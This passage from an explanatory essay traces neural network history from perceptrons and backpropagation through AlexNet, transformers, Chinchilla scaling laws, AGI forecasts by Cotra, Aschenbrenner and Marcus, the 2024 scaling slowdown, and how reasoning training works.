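- only the second input on, output on: w₂ ≥ θ
- both inputs on, output off: w₁ + w₂ < θ

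Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be more than θ, but the last line requires it to be less. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so longer training or a faster computer would not help.

Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) gives an example in which the hidden unit has a weight of 1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5, a weight of 1 from each input and a weight of −2 from the hidden unit. It receives 1 and switches on when one input is on, but receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off when both are on.

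In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert, a mathematician, published *Perceptrons*, a book analysing machines like Rosenblatt's. They limited how many sensors each association unit could be connected to, because they thought parallel machines were interesting only if each part did a small, local job. They proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of active sensors is odd or even only if at least one association unit is connected to every sensor. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, it needs units whose number of connections grows with the size of the grid. Ordinary computer programs do both tasks easily. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. His reply is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but not as a general-purpose machine.

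Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with several trained layers. Rumelhart and colleagues point out that Minsky and Papert had themselves noted that enough hidden units can produce any required mapping from inputs to outputs. But nobody had a dependable rule for training those units. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that adding layers would prove "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem.

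Researchers were already leaving neural networks before *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969, though popular histories often blame the book for ending the research. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had repeatedly failed to train two layers of a network, and by about 1965 it was moving to adaptive filters, which engineers later used in modems and telephone lines. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran into the same difficulty and switched to building the robot Shakey. Rosenblatt kept going until his death in 1971 but could not raise the money for the large machines he wanted.

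The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that symbolic AI's growing authority and control of resources turned the debate into an official verdict that neural networks had to be abandoned. He is right that the proofs did not justify this verdict. But Widrow gave up too, even though he had no stake in symbolic AI, so the technical obstacle was real.

### Backpropagation

When a network with hidden units gives a wrong answer, the training data include the correct output but not what each hidden unit should have done. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) popularised a method for working this out. It replaced the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve. A slight change in a weight usually has no effect on a threshold unit's output, so it gives no clue about which way to adjust the weight. With a smooth curve, every small change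 in a weight produces a small change in the error, which calculus can predict.

The calculation has two passes. In the forward pass, each layer computes its outputs from those of the layer below. The backward pass starts at the top, where each output unit's error signal is (correct output minus actual output) times the slope of the unit's curve. For the usual curve, the slope at output y is y(1 − y). To get a hidden unit's error signal, the program multiplies the error signal of each unit the hidden unit feeds by the connecting weight, adds the results and multiplies the sum by the hidden unit's own slope. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error signal of the unit it leads to times the output of the unit it comes from.

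Suppose an output unit gives 0.7 when the right answer is 1. Its error is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and its slope is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so its error signal is 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.063. A hidden unit with an output of 0.5 connects to the output unit through a weight of 2. The hidden unit's slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so its error signal is 0.063 × 2 × 0.25, or about 0.03. This signal is positive, so the program adjusts the weights to make the hidden unit more active. In principle, repeating this step layer by layer trains a network of any depth.

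cybertronai's *XOR* gives the result for exclusive-or: a network with two hidden units learned it in about 558 passes through the four cases. A test with two family trees, one English and one Italian, was more revealing. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about who was related to whom, and it correctly completed the other four. One hidden unit had come to represent a person's generation and another the branch of the family, although the inputs contained neither.

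The main worry was that training would stop at a "local minimum", where every small change makes the error worse even though a much better solution exists. The researchers rarely saw this happen, and adding a few connections usually solved the problem. But these networks were tiny. In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert predicted that the method would fail on large problems.

### The second decline

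Backpropagation produced useful systems. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained networks to read handwritten postcodes and later bank cheques. These networks used convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so a network that learns to detect a stroke in one corner can detect it anywhere. Kunihiko Fukushima had used a similar design in 1980, and Rumelhart and colleagues had used one to distinguish Ts from Cs. But by the late 1990s most machine learning researchers had moved to other methods.

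One problem was that error signals shrink on their way down through a network. The sigmoid's slope, y(1 − y), is never more than 0.25. With weights of about 1, the signal falls to a quarter or less at each layer. After ten layers less than a millionth remains, so the lowest layers hardly learn. Sepp Hochreiter, then a student in Munich, analysed this problem in 1991. Larger weights can instead make the signals grow out of control.

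Researchers also lacked enough data and computing power. A network with many weights and few examples tends to memorise them and do badly on new ones. The standard collection of handwritten digits had 60,000 training images, which was large for the time, and training on it could take days.

Meanwhile, the support vector machine offered an attractive alternative to neural networks. It separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its training problem has no local minima, and it works well with little data. In a 1998 comparison by LeCun and his colleagues, a support vector machine matched their network LeNet-5 at reading digits, each with an error rate of 0.8%. Reading digits was one of the best applications for neural networks, and support vector machines outperformed them on many smaller data sets.

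### AlexNet

In 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland returned to handwritten digits with essentially the same algorithm used in the 1980s. They used a plain network with about 12 million weights, many artificially distorted copies of the training images, and a graphics card, a chip made for video games that does thousands of simple calculations at once. The error rate fell to 0.35%, a record at the time. In a network of that depth, shrinking error signals had mostly slowed training, and the faster chip made up for it.

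The result that changed the field came two years later, in a contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had gathered from the internet. Entrants trained programs on 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, and each program had five guesses at the category of each new image. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet. Their entry missed the right category for 15.3% of images. The runner-up, which relied on image features designed by hand, missed it for 26.2%. The best entry of 2011 had missed it for 25.8%, so the older methods had stopped improving. Training one AlexNet took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards.

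Most of AlexNet's techniques were old, including backpropagation and convolution, which dated from the 1980s or earlier. But it was much larger than LeNet-5, with about 60 million weights compared with about 60,000, and its training set had twenty times as many images, which were also larger and more varied.

Dropout and a simpler type of unit were new or recent ingredients. Dropout, which Hinton's group introduced that year, switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, which makes memorising harder. The simpler unit outputs zero when its total input is negative and the total itself otherwise. Its slope is 1 whenever it is active, so error signals pass through it without shrinking. In a test on a smaller network, Krizhevsky and his colleagues found that this unit made training about six times faster. If computing power doubles every two years, hardware improvements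 take about five years to produce the same gain.

### The transformer

Language was harder for neural networks because a word's meaning can depend on another word far away. The leading networks of the mid-2010s, called recurrent networks, read a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. The summary tended to lose early words. Recurrent networks also made poor use of chips designed to do thousands of calculations at once, because the computer had to finish each word before starting the next.

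In 2014 researchers in Montreal added a mechanism called attention, which let a recurrent translation network use information from any word of the original sentence. Three years later eight researchers, most of them at Google, removed the recurrence, kept the attention and called the result the transformer. For each token, it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies a token's query entry by entry with the key of each token it may use, then adds up the products to get a score. It converts these scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. In "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", a trained network can give "trophy" a high weight when it processes "it". During training, a transformer can process every word at once.

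The largest version of the original transformer trained for three and a half days on eight graphics cards and set a record for English-to-German translation. By 2019 OpenAI had trained GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion weights that could write several coherent paragraphs.

### Was computing power or ideas the missing input?

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued from 1976 that AI lacked raw computing power. In 1998 he estimated that AI programs had run at about a million instructions per second until 1990. He attributed this to researchers using progress in hardware to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. By 1998 AI programs had about 500 times as much power, and he thought methods once dismissed as fruitless were starting to work.

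In *The Bitter Lesson*, the best-known statement of this view, the computer scientist Sutton (2019) argues that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and then a general method that can use far more computing overtakes these programs. He gives four examples. In chess, deep search beat carefully designed programs, and in Go, search combined with learning from self-play did the same. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed features, as the 2012 contest illustrates.

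The opposing view is that each return also needed new ideas, which nobody could schedule. The first stall fits this view better. A larger or faster Mark I would still have had only one trained layer, and the four inequalities would still have held. The hardware of the time was also sufficient to train a network on exclusive-or. At roughly 200 arithmetic operations per example, 558 passes through the four cases take under half a million operations. The IBM 704 that Rosenblatt used in 1958 could have done this in a couple of minutes.

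In a discussion of *the perceptron controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one participant suggests that 1960s hardware could have trained a network with about 20,000 weights, about the size of several successful networks of the 1990s. A computer engineer replies that such a network must read every weight to produce each output, which made it far more expensive to run than conventional programs that reuse one small processor. Earlier backpropagation might therefore have rescued the research without producing much that anyone would buy.

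The second stall fits Moravec's and Sutton's arguments much better. Cireșan's team succeeded with an old algorithm, mainly because it had a faster chip and more training images. The simpler units and dropout improved AlexNet, but neural networks would probably have caught up a few years later without them. Faster chips were still not enough on their own, since people also had to collect and label more than a million photographs.

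The transformer supports both views, since it was a new idea and much of its value came from letting researchers use more computing. Sutton allows for this when he writes that speech recognition advanced once computing became plentiful and "a means was found to put it to good use". Convolution also builds in the human knowledge that an object remains the same object when it moves across an image. Sutton's lesson is better read as advice about which ideas to look for than as a claim that ideas don't matter.

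His examples are also all problems that computing eventually helped solve, so they can't show how many others it will help solve. The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the pattern but asks which problems are enough like search and learning for it to hold, and what to do about the rest.

A believer could reply that good ideas turn up once computers are cheap enough to test them. Backpropagation is some evidence for this, because several people found it independently. The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa published the core calculation in 1970, in a thesis on rounding errors. Paul Werbos described it in his 1974 thesis, and David Parker and LeCun had each found a version by 1985. But a good idea can also go unused for years, since the paper that made the method popular came 16 years after Linnainmaa's thesis.

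It was also hard to tell at the time which kind of stall the field was in, because in both 1965 and 1995 researchers saw networks do well on small problems and badly on large ones. A computer a thousand times more powerful would have done little for Rosenblatt, but if LeCun had had one, along with enough labelled images, the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition might have come years earlier.

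## 2020 to mid-2024: scaling laws and the forecasts built on them

By 2019 researchers knew that larger neural networks trained on more data usually did better, but they could not say how much better. With scaling laws, a developer could train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before paying to train it. Believers soon used these curves to argue that AGI mainly required more compute, and some estimated when it would arrive. Skeptics objected that predicting text is different from understanding it, that the curves might not hold, and that the supply of text would run out.

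### The first scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) described experiments at OpenAI with transformers trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The team varied the size of the models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and the amount of training text from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They also varied the models' shape, from narrow networks with many layers to wide ones with few. They measured the loss, the average penalty per token, on text the models had not seen in training.

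The loss followed power laws, so multiplying an input by a fixed factor always cut the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the number of parameters cut it by about 5%, provided there was enough text and training time. Ten times as much compute, used efficiently, cut it by about 11%, and this trend held over a hundred-million-fold range of compute. The model's shape, such as its depth and width, hardly mattered.

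The results also implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only about 1.8 times as much text. Most developers did something similar. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on the same number.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trends had to end. Text is never fully predictable, so the loss can't fall to zero. Their formulas also contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters, where the one based on compute predicted a lower loss than the one based on data allowed for the amount of text used. A model of that size would have been many times larger than any they had trained, and they warned that their estimate of where the contradiction occurred could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

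### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that the earlier advice on dividing compute between model size and training text was wrong. At DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They looked for the best balance in three ways: training models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, trying different sizes at nine fixed compute budgets, and fitting a formula to all the results. Each method implied that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, so that both roughly triple when compute increases tenfold.

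The earlier mistake came partly from the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it during a run, and a model does best if the schedule matches the run's planned length. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and read off losses partway through, which made training on less text look worse than it was and distorted the comparison between adding text and adding parameters. Most of their models were also very small. The contradiction they found at a trillion parameters came from using so little text, so the new advice largely removes it.

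To test the advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter as many parameters (70 billion) and more than four times as many training tokens (1.4 trillion). Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test and cost less to run. The resulting rule of thumb was 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers now train smaller models on far more text because smaller models cost less per use.

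### The formula and a worked example

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite text. A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

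Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. Making both the model and the text ten times larger therefore takes about 100 times the compute. Starting from Chinchilla, the formula gives:

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
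|---|---|---|
| Loss from finite model size | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Loss from finite text | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Reducible loss (sum of the two) | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

The reducible part halves, but the total falls by only about 6%. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 16%. Another hundredfold increase would halve the reducible part again, for a smaller absolute gain.

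The published values were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from the dot colours in a published chart and found that the formula fitted them poorly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the values too much, and their fitting program had stopped too early. Their formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although they had used 20 for Chinchilla, the ratio their other two methods supported. The corrected fit also gives about 20. With the corrected fit, the reducible loss in the example falls from about 0.16 to 0.07.

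The correction leaves the main advice intact, but it raises E from 1.69 to 1.82. That difference is as large as the gain the table shows for 100 times more compute. Even with hundreds of training runs, researchers could not say precisely how much room for improvement was left.

### From predicting text to doing tasks

The formula predicts only loss. A forecast of AGI also needs a link between loss and ability, and nobody had a formula for that. Chinchilla's results show that lower loss usually comes with greater ability, but not in every subject. On exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6%, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla's average was already higher than professional forecasters had expected of any model by June 2023. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects but worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

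Some abilities also seemed to appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. They called these abilities "emergent" and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, forecasters could learn little from a smooth loss curve about what the next model could do.

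Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently, will score about 0.1%. At 80% per digit it will score 11%, and at 95% it will score 60%. Its arithmetic has improved steadily, but its score seems to jump from almost zero. When they gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

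A jump in a score needn't mean a jump in the underlying skill. But a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the jump matters to anyone who needs the answer. Forecasters can sometimes avoid this problem by tracking a finer measure. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the model's success on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth. It also described a task on which larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolation worked for some abilities, but it was hard to know in advance which ones.

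### The scaling hypothesis

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, was an early argument that lower loss would lead to general intelligence. Gwern wrote it after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically to do so.

Gwern asked what a model has to learn as its error, measured in bits per character, falls. A model that knows nothing needs 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. People achieve about 0.7. A good model still makes errors that a person wouldn't, such as forgetting that a character has died or not knowing that ice cream in a freezer won't melt. These cases are rare, so fixing them barely changes the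 average. Gwern estimated that always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" instead of guessing saves less than 0.02 bits per character. Believers were therefore untroubled by small reductions in error, since they thought the last improvements would require the most intelligence.

The "strong scaling hypothesis" is that a simple network will develop sophisticated behaviour if it is large enough and has varied enough data, because such behaviour is the easiest way to predict everything. Gwern contrasted this with the view he attributed to DeepMind, that researchers would also have to find the right algorithms piece by piece. He admitted the argument felt "too much like a magic trick". A perfect predictor of text might have to be intelligent, but training one might take more text than exists, or the model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason.

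Gwern mistakenly wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The first number is in bits and the second is in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. If anything, this helps his case, since the gain in ability came from a smaller improvement in prediction than he thought.

Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern concluded that the hypothesis had held up. He had been wrong to think that GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. In 2020 he had also imagined a model 100 times larger that learned from video and photographs as well as text, and used trial and reward to practise thousands of tasks, such as coding. In October 2025 he added a note that this had roughly come true. That is a good record, but it supports a broader claim than the one about predicting text. The systems of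 2025 combined scale with reasoning training, so their success doesn't show that scale alone would have been enough.

### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive, which the scaling hypothesis did not specify. Cold Takes describes TAI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, for example by automating all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. TAI is related to AGI but defined by its effects.

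Ajeya Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, using several comparisons with biology. Her lowest estimate was the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, around 10^24 operations. Her highest was all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, around 10^41. The estimates in between were for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain, with the amount of training data extrapolated from machine learning results. She spread 90% of her probability over these estimates and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low.

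She then forecast how fast better algorithms would reduce the requirement, how fast computing would get cheaper and how much developers would spend. The probability for a given year was the chance that the largest training run developers could afford would meet the requirement. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

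Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that the amount of computation a brain does is weak evidence of how much a very different machine will need. Moravec's forecasts, which also compared computers with brains, had the same weakness. The largest of Cotra's anchors is also 10^17 times the smallest, so her forecast depends heavily on how she weighted them.

The inputs, at least, have grown faster than Cotra expected. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), puts the improvement at about threefold a year. In 2022, Cotra moved her own 50% date to about 2040, and Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based models now give central estimates in the 2030s.

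### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

*From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), an essay from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Aschenbrenner counted orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The compute used for leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and better algorithms had reduced the compute needed for a given result at about the same rate. Multiplied together, these gains made "effective compute" grow about tenfold a year. He added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", such as letting models write out their steps or use tools.

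By this count, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. Aschenbrenner compared the gain in ability to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He expected effective compute to grow by another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5, and therefore expected a similar jump in ability. He thought the resulting system could do the work of an AI researcher and essentially any remote job.

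Aschenbrenner's best guess of five orders of magnitude is higher than his own yearly rates imply. Tenfold growth each year for four years gives four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000. The fifth depends on a computing cluster costing more than $100 billion, which he called plausible but less certain than a smaller one. His comparison of models with children is a bigger problem, because school ages are not a unit of measurement and nothing in the scaling laws implies that equal steps in compute bring equal steps in maturity. GPT-4 could pass many high-school exams but lacked a teenager's ability to learn a job over several months. Aschenbrenner warned that his error bars were large and that progress could stall if developers ran out of text for training.

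His forecast of the inputs has held up well. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, and effective compute about tenfold. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity had grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Developers have also taught models to reason before answering and to operate a computer, two of the abilities he listed as missing.

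The deadline for the forecast of AGI itself is still a year away. Genewein and colleagues report that by 2026 AI had translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. But GPT-6 Astra still failed more than half of the multi-step business workflows described earlier, so it can't yet do every remote job.

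### Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus made the best-known case against scaling in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. He argued that scaling laws are only observations and that predicting words is not the same as "genuine comprehension". The second point is another way of saying that a model's loss does not establish its abilities, and he was right that the scaling laws could not connect the two. He also made several claims that can be checked against later models.

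Marcus wrote that scaling was starting to falter on truthfulness, common sense, toxicity and reasoning. Chinchilla, announced later that month, had mixed results. On a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, it scored 43.6% without examples, compared with Gopher's 29.5%, so better pre-training alone could make a model more truthful in this sense. On common sense, it improved only from 70.1% to 74.9% on one test and not at all on another. It was no less toxic than Gopher. Developers later reduced toxic output mainly with human feedback, which supports his view that scale would not fix toxicity.

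His claim about reasoning has held up worst. In 2021 the best models solved about 5% of the problems in MATH, a collection of high-school competition questions. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the test, argued that simply scaling up would be impractical. Models reached 50% by mid-2022 and over 90% by 2024, as Aschenbrenner recounts. But the first model to reach 50%, Google's Minerva, relied on more than scale. It had extra training on mathematical text, wrote out its steps and chose the most common of many answers. The paper was too pessimistic about the pace but right that new methods would help.

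Marcus also argued that deep learning often fails in new situations. He cited a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack, in which a program built on hand-written rules scored three times as high as the best neural network. NetHack creates a new dungeon for each game, so players can't memorise it. Astra's best result on the unfamiliar worlds of ARC-AGI-3 makes Marcus's general claim hard to defend, although that result depended on the set-up.

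Marcus had a stronger case about radiology. Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. Marcus noted in 2022 that it had not replaced a single radiologist. Hinton, a believer, was wrong, but his error shows that a job is harder to automate than one of its tasks. It is little evidence about whether larger models would keep improving.

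Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not reach AGI. That description fits much of the essay, and people in the field did hold the view he opposed. In May 2022 the DeepMind researcher Nando de Freitas declared, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" But the essay also suggested that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns, and GPT-4 appeared a year later. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), Marcus argued that the slower gains reported in late 2024 had proved him right about the limits of scaling alone, but those reports don't show that deep learning was already approaching diminishing returns in 2022.

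### Running out of text

Chinchilla made the supply of text much more important. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion. If the supply of text stopped growing at 14 trillion tokens, the published fit implies that finite text would add about 0.086 to the loss, however large the model became. Going from 700 billion parameters to an infinite number would remove only the 0.038 that comes from the model's finite size.

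*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training sets with the amount of public text written by people. The first version projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026. A revised version estimated that, if trends continued, models would be trained on roughly all public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers kept using more text than the Chinchilla ratio called for, as many did. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, over 200 per parameter. Aschenbrenner estimated that removing duplicates from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, left about 30 trillion tokens. Developers can reuse text, but he cited research in which the benefit had almost vanished after 16 passes.

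The period in which Villalobos and colleagues expected the text to be used up has now begun, and progress has continued. This doesn't contradict their forecast, because they thought that text generated by models, data from other fields and more efficient learning might keep progress going. AI companies rarely publish what they train on, so outsiders can't tell how close the leading developers are to using all the text. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data from the models' own attempts at tasks, although they also think current methods could reach their limits by the end of the decade. Such training works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming.

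## Late 2024 to 2026: slower gains from larger models and the turn to reasoning

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that the largest new models were improving less than their developers had expected. This reported slowdown is the best recent candidate for a wall in AI progress, because it occurred in pre-training, the stage that the scaling laws describe. AI kept improving as developers turned to reasoning training, and in 2026 pre-training began to produce large gains again.

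### The reports of a plateau

The reports centred on Orion, the model OpenAI was training to follow GPT-4. The Information reported that the pace of improvement was slowing and that OpenAI was prioritising its reasoning models. Orion beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3, and some employees thought it was no better than its predecessors at coding. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a digest of the coverage, adds that Orion had matched GPT-4 after completing only a quarter of its training.

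A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV described similar trouble at two rivals. Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus did better than the previous version, but not by as much as it should have, given its size and cost. Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's weak coding partly on a lack of code to train on.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. In December he told a conference in Vancouver that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. His reason was that computing power keeps growing while the internet's supply of text does not.

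Sam Altman responded to the reports by posting "There is no wall." Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* interpreted this as a denial of the reports' implications more than of their facts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would bet on the scaling laws continuing but was not certain, and he named a shortage of data as one thing that could derail progress. The research firm SemiAnalysis dismissed the leaks as vague and pointed to companies' spending, such as Amazon's plan to supply Anthropic with 400,000 chips. That spending shows the companies believed scaling would continue to work, though they could have been wrong.

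The leaks were anonymous, but they came from three companies and broadly agreed. Sparks (2024) read too much into them in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, taking them as mounting evidence that AI's exponential growth might be ending. OpenAI had already released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, two months earlier.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. The company charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, its standard model at the time. Altman warned that GPT-4.5 was a giant, expensive model that would not top the benchmarks. Smaller reasoning models beat it at mathematics and coding, and within two months OpenAI said it would stop offering the model to developers.

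GPT-5 followed in August. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, called it "uneventful". The post's list of ideas about AGI had been drafted before the launch and was left unchanged afterwards. One of the main changes in GPT-5 was that the system itself decided whether a question needed long reasoning, and users reported that it often decided wrongly.

OpenAI did not scale up pre-training for GPT-5, which Marcus cites as a sign that scaling is running out. Each earlier numbered GPT had used roughly 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before, and another such step would have taken about 10^27 operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. According to SemiAnalysis, o1, its successor o3 and GPT-5 all started from the same pre-trained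 model, GPT-4o, and OpenAI's gains over 18 months came entirely from training after pre-training. GPT-4.5 is a better test of larger pre-training, though its increase in compute was closer to tenfold than a hundredfold.

Test scores rose quickly during the same year. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced an October 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment backed by 30 countries. Since around the start of the year, the best scores had risen from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, from 10% to 25% on FrontierMath, and from 75% to 85% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Bengio and colleagues concluded that these gains had come mostly without larger training runs.

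### How reasoning training works

Reasoning training is a form of reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and reward. Developers start with a pre-trained model and a large collection of problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or programs that must pass a set of tests. A typical round has four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem. Each is a long written chain of steps ending in an answer, and the attempts differ because the program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities.
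2. A checking program gives each attempt 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from the score of each attempt.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that every token in an above-average attempt becomes slightly more likely, and every token in a below-average one slightly less likely.

The process then repeats with other problems, many thousands of times. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing. The problems therefore have to be ones the model solves only some of the time, and a better pre-trained model can start on harder ones.

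This is a wasteful way to learn. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever pointed out that a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a single score, which then applies to all of them. A good idea in a failed attempt therefore counts as a mistake. He suggested training a "value function", which estimates partway through whether an attempt is going well. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game ends. He said this would save compute, but that the simpler method could achieve the same results more slowly.

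The need for a checker also means that reasoning models improve more in some subjects than in others. Marcus predicted in February 2025 that extra reasoning would help mainly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate huge amounts of verified data, and would do badly on open-ended problems in the real world. Results that autumn partly supported his prediction. Bengio and colleagues found the most striking gains where answers are easy to verify, while success rates on realistic workplace tests, such as simulated customer service, stayed below 40%.

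### Why longer reasoning helps, and what it costs

A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it produces. If it writes 10,000 tokens of working before answering, it can use about 10,000 times as much arithmetic as if it answered at once, and each step can build on earlier ones. To multiply 37 by 48, for example, it can write that 37 × 50 is 1,850, then subtract 74 to get 1,776. It can also check a result or abandon an approach that isn't working. Reasoning training rewards these habits whenever they lead to more right answers.

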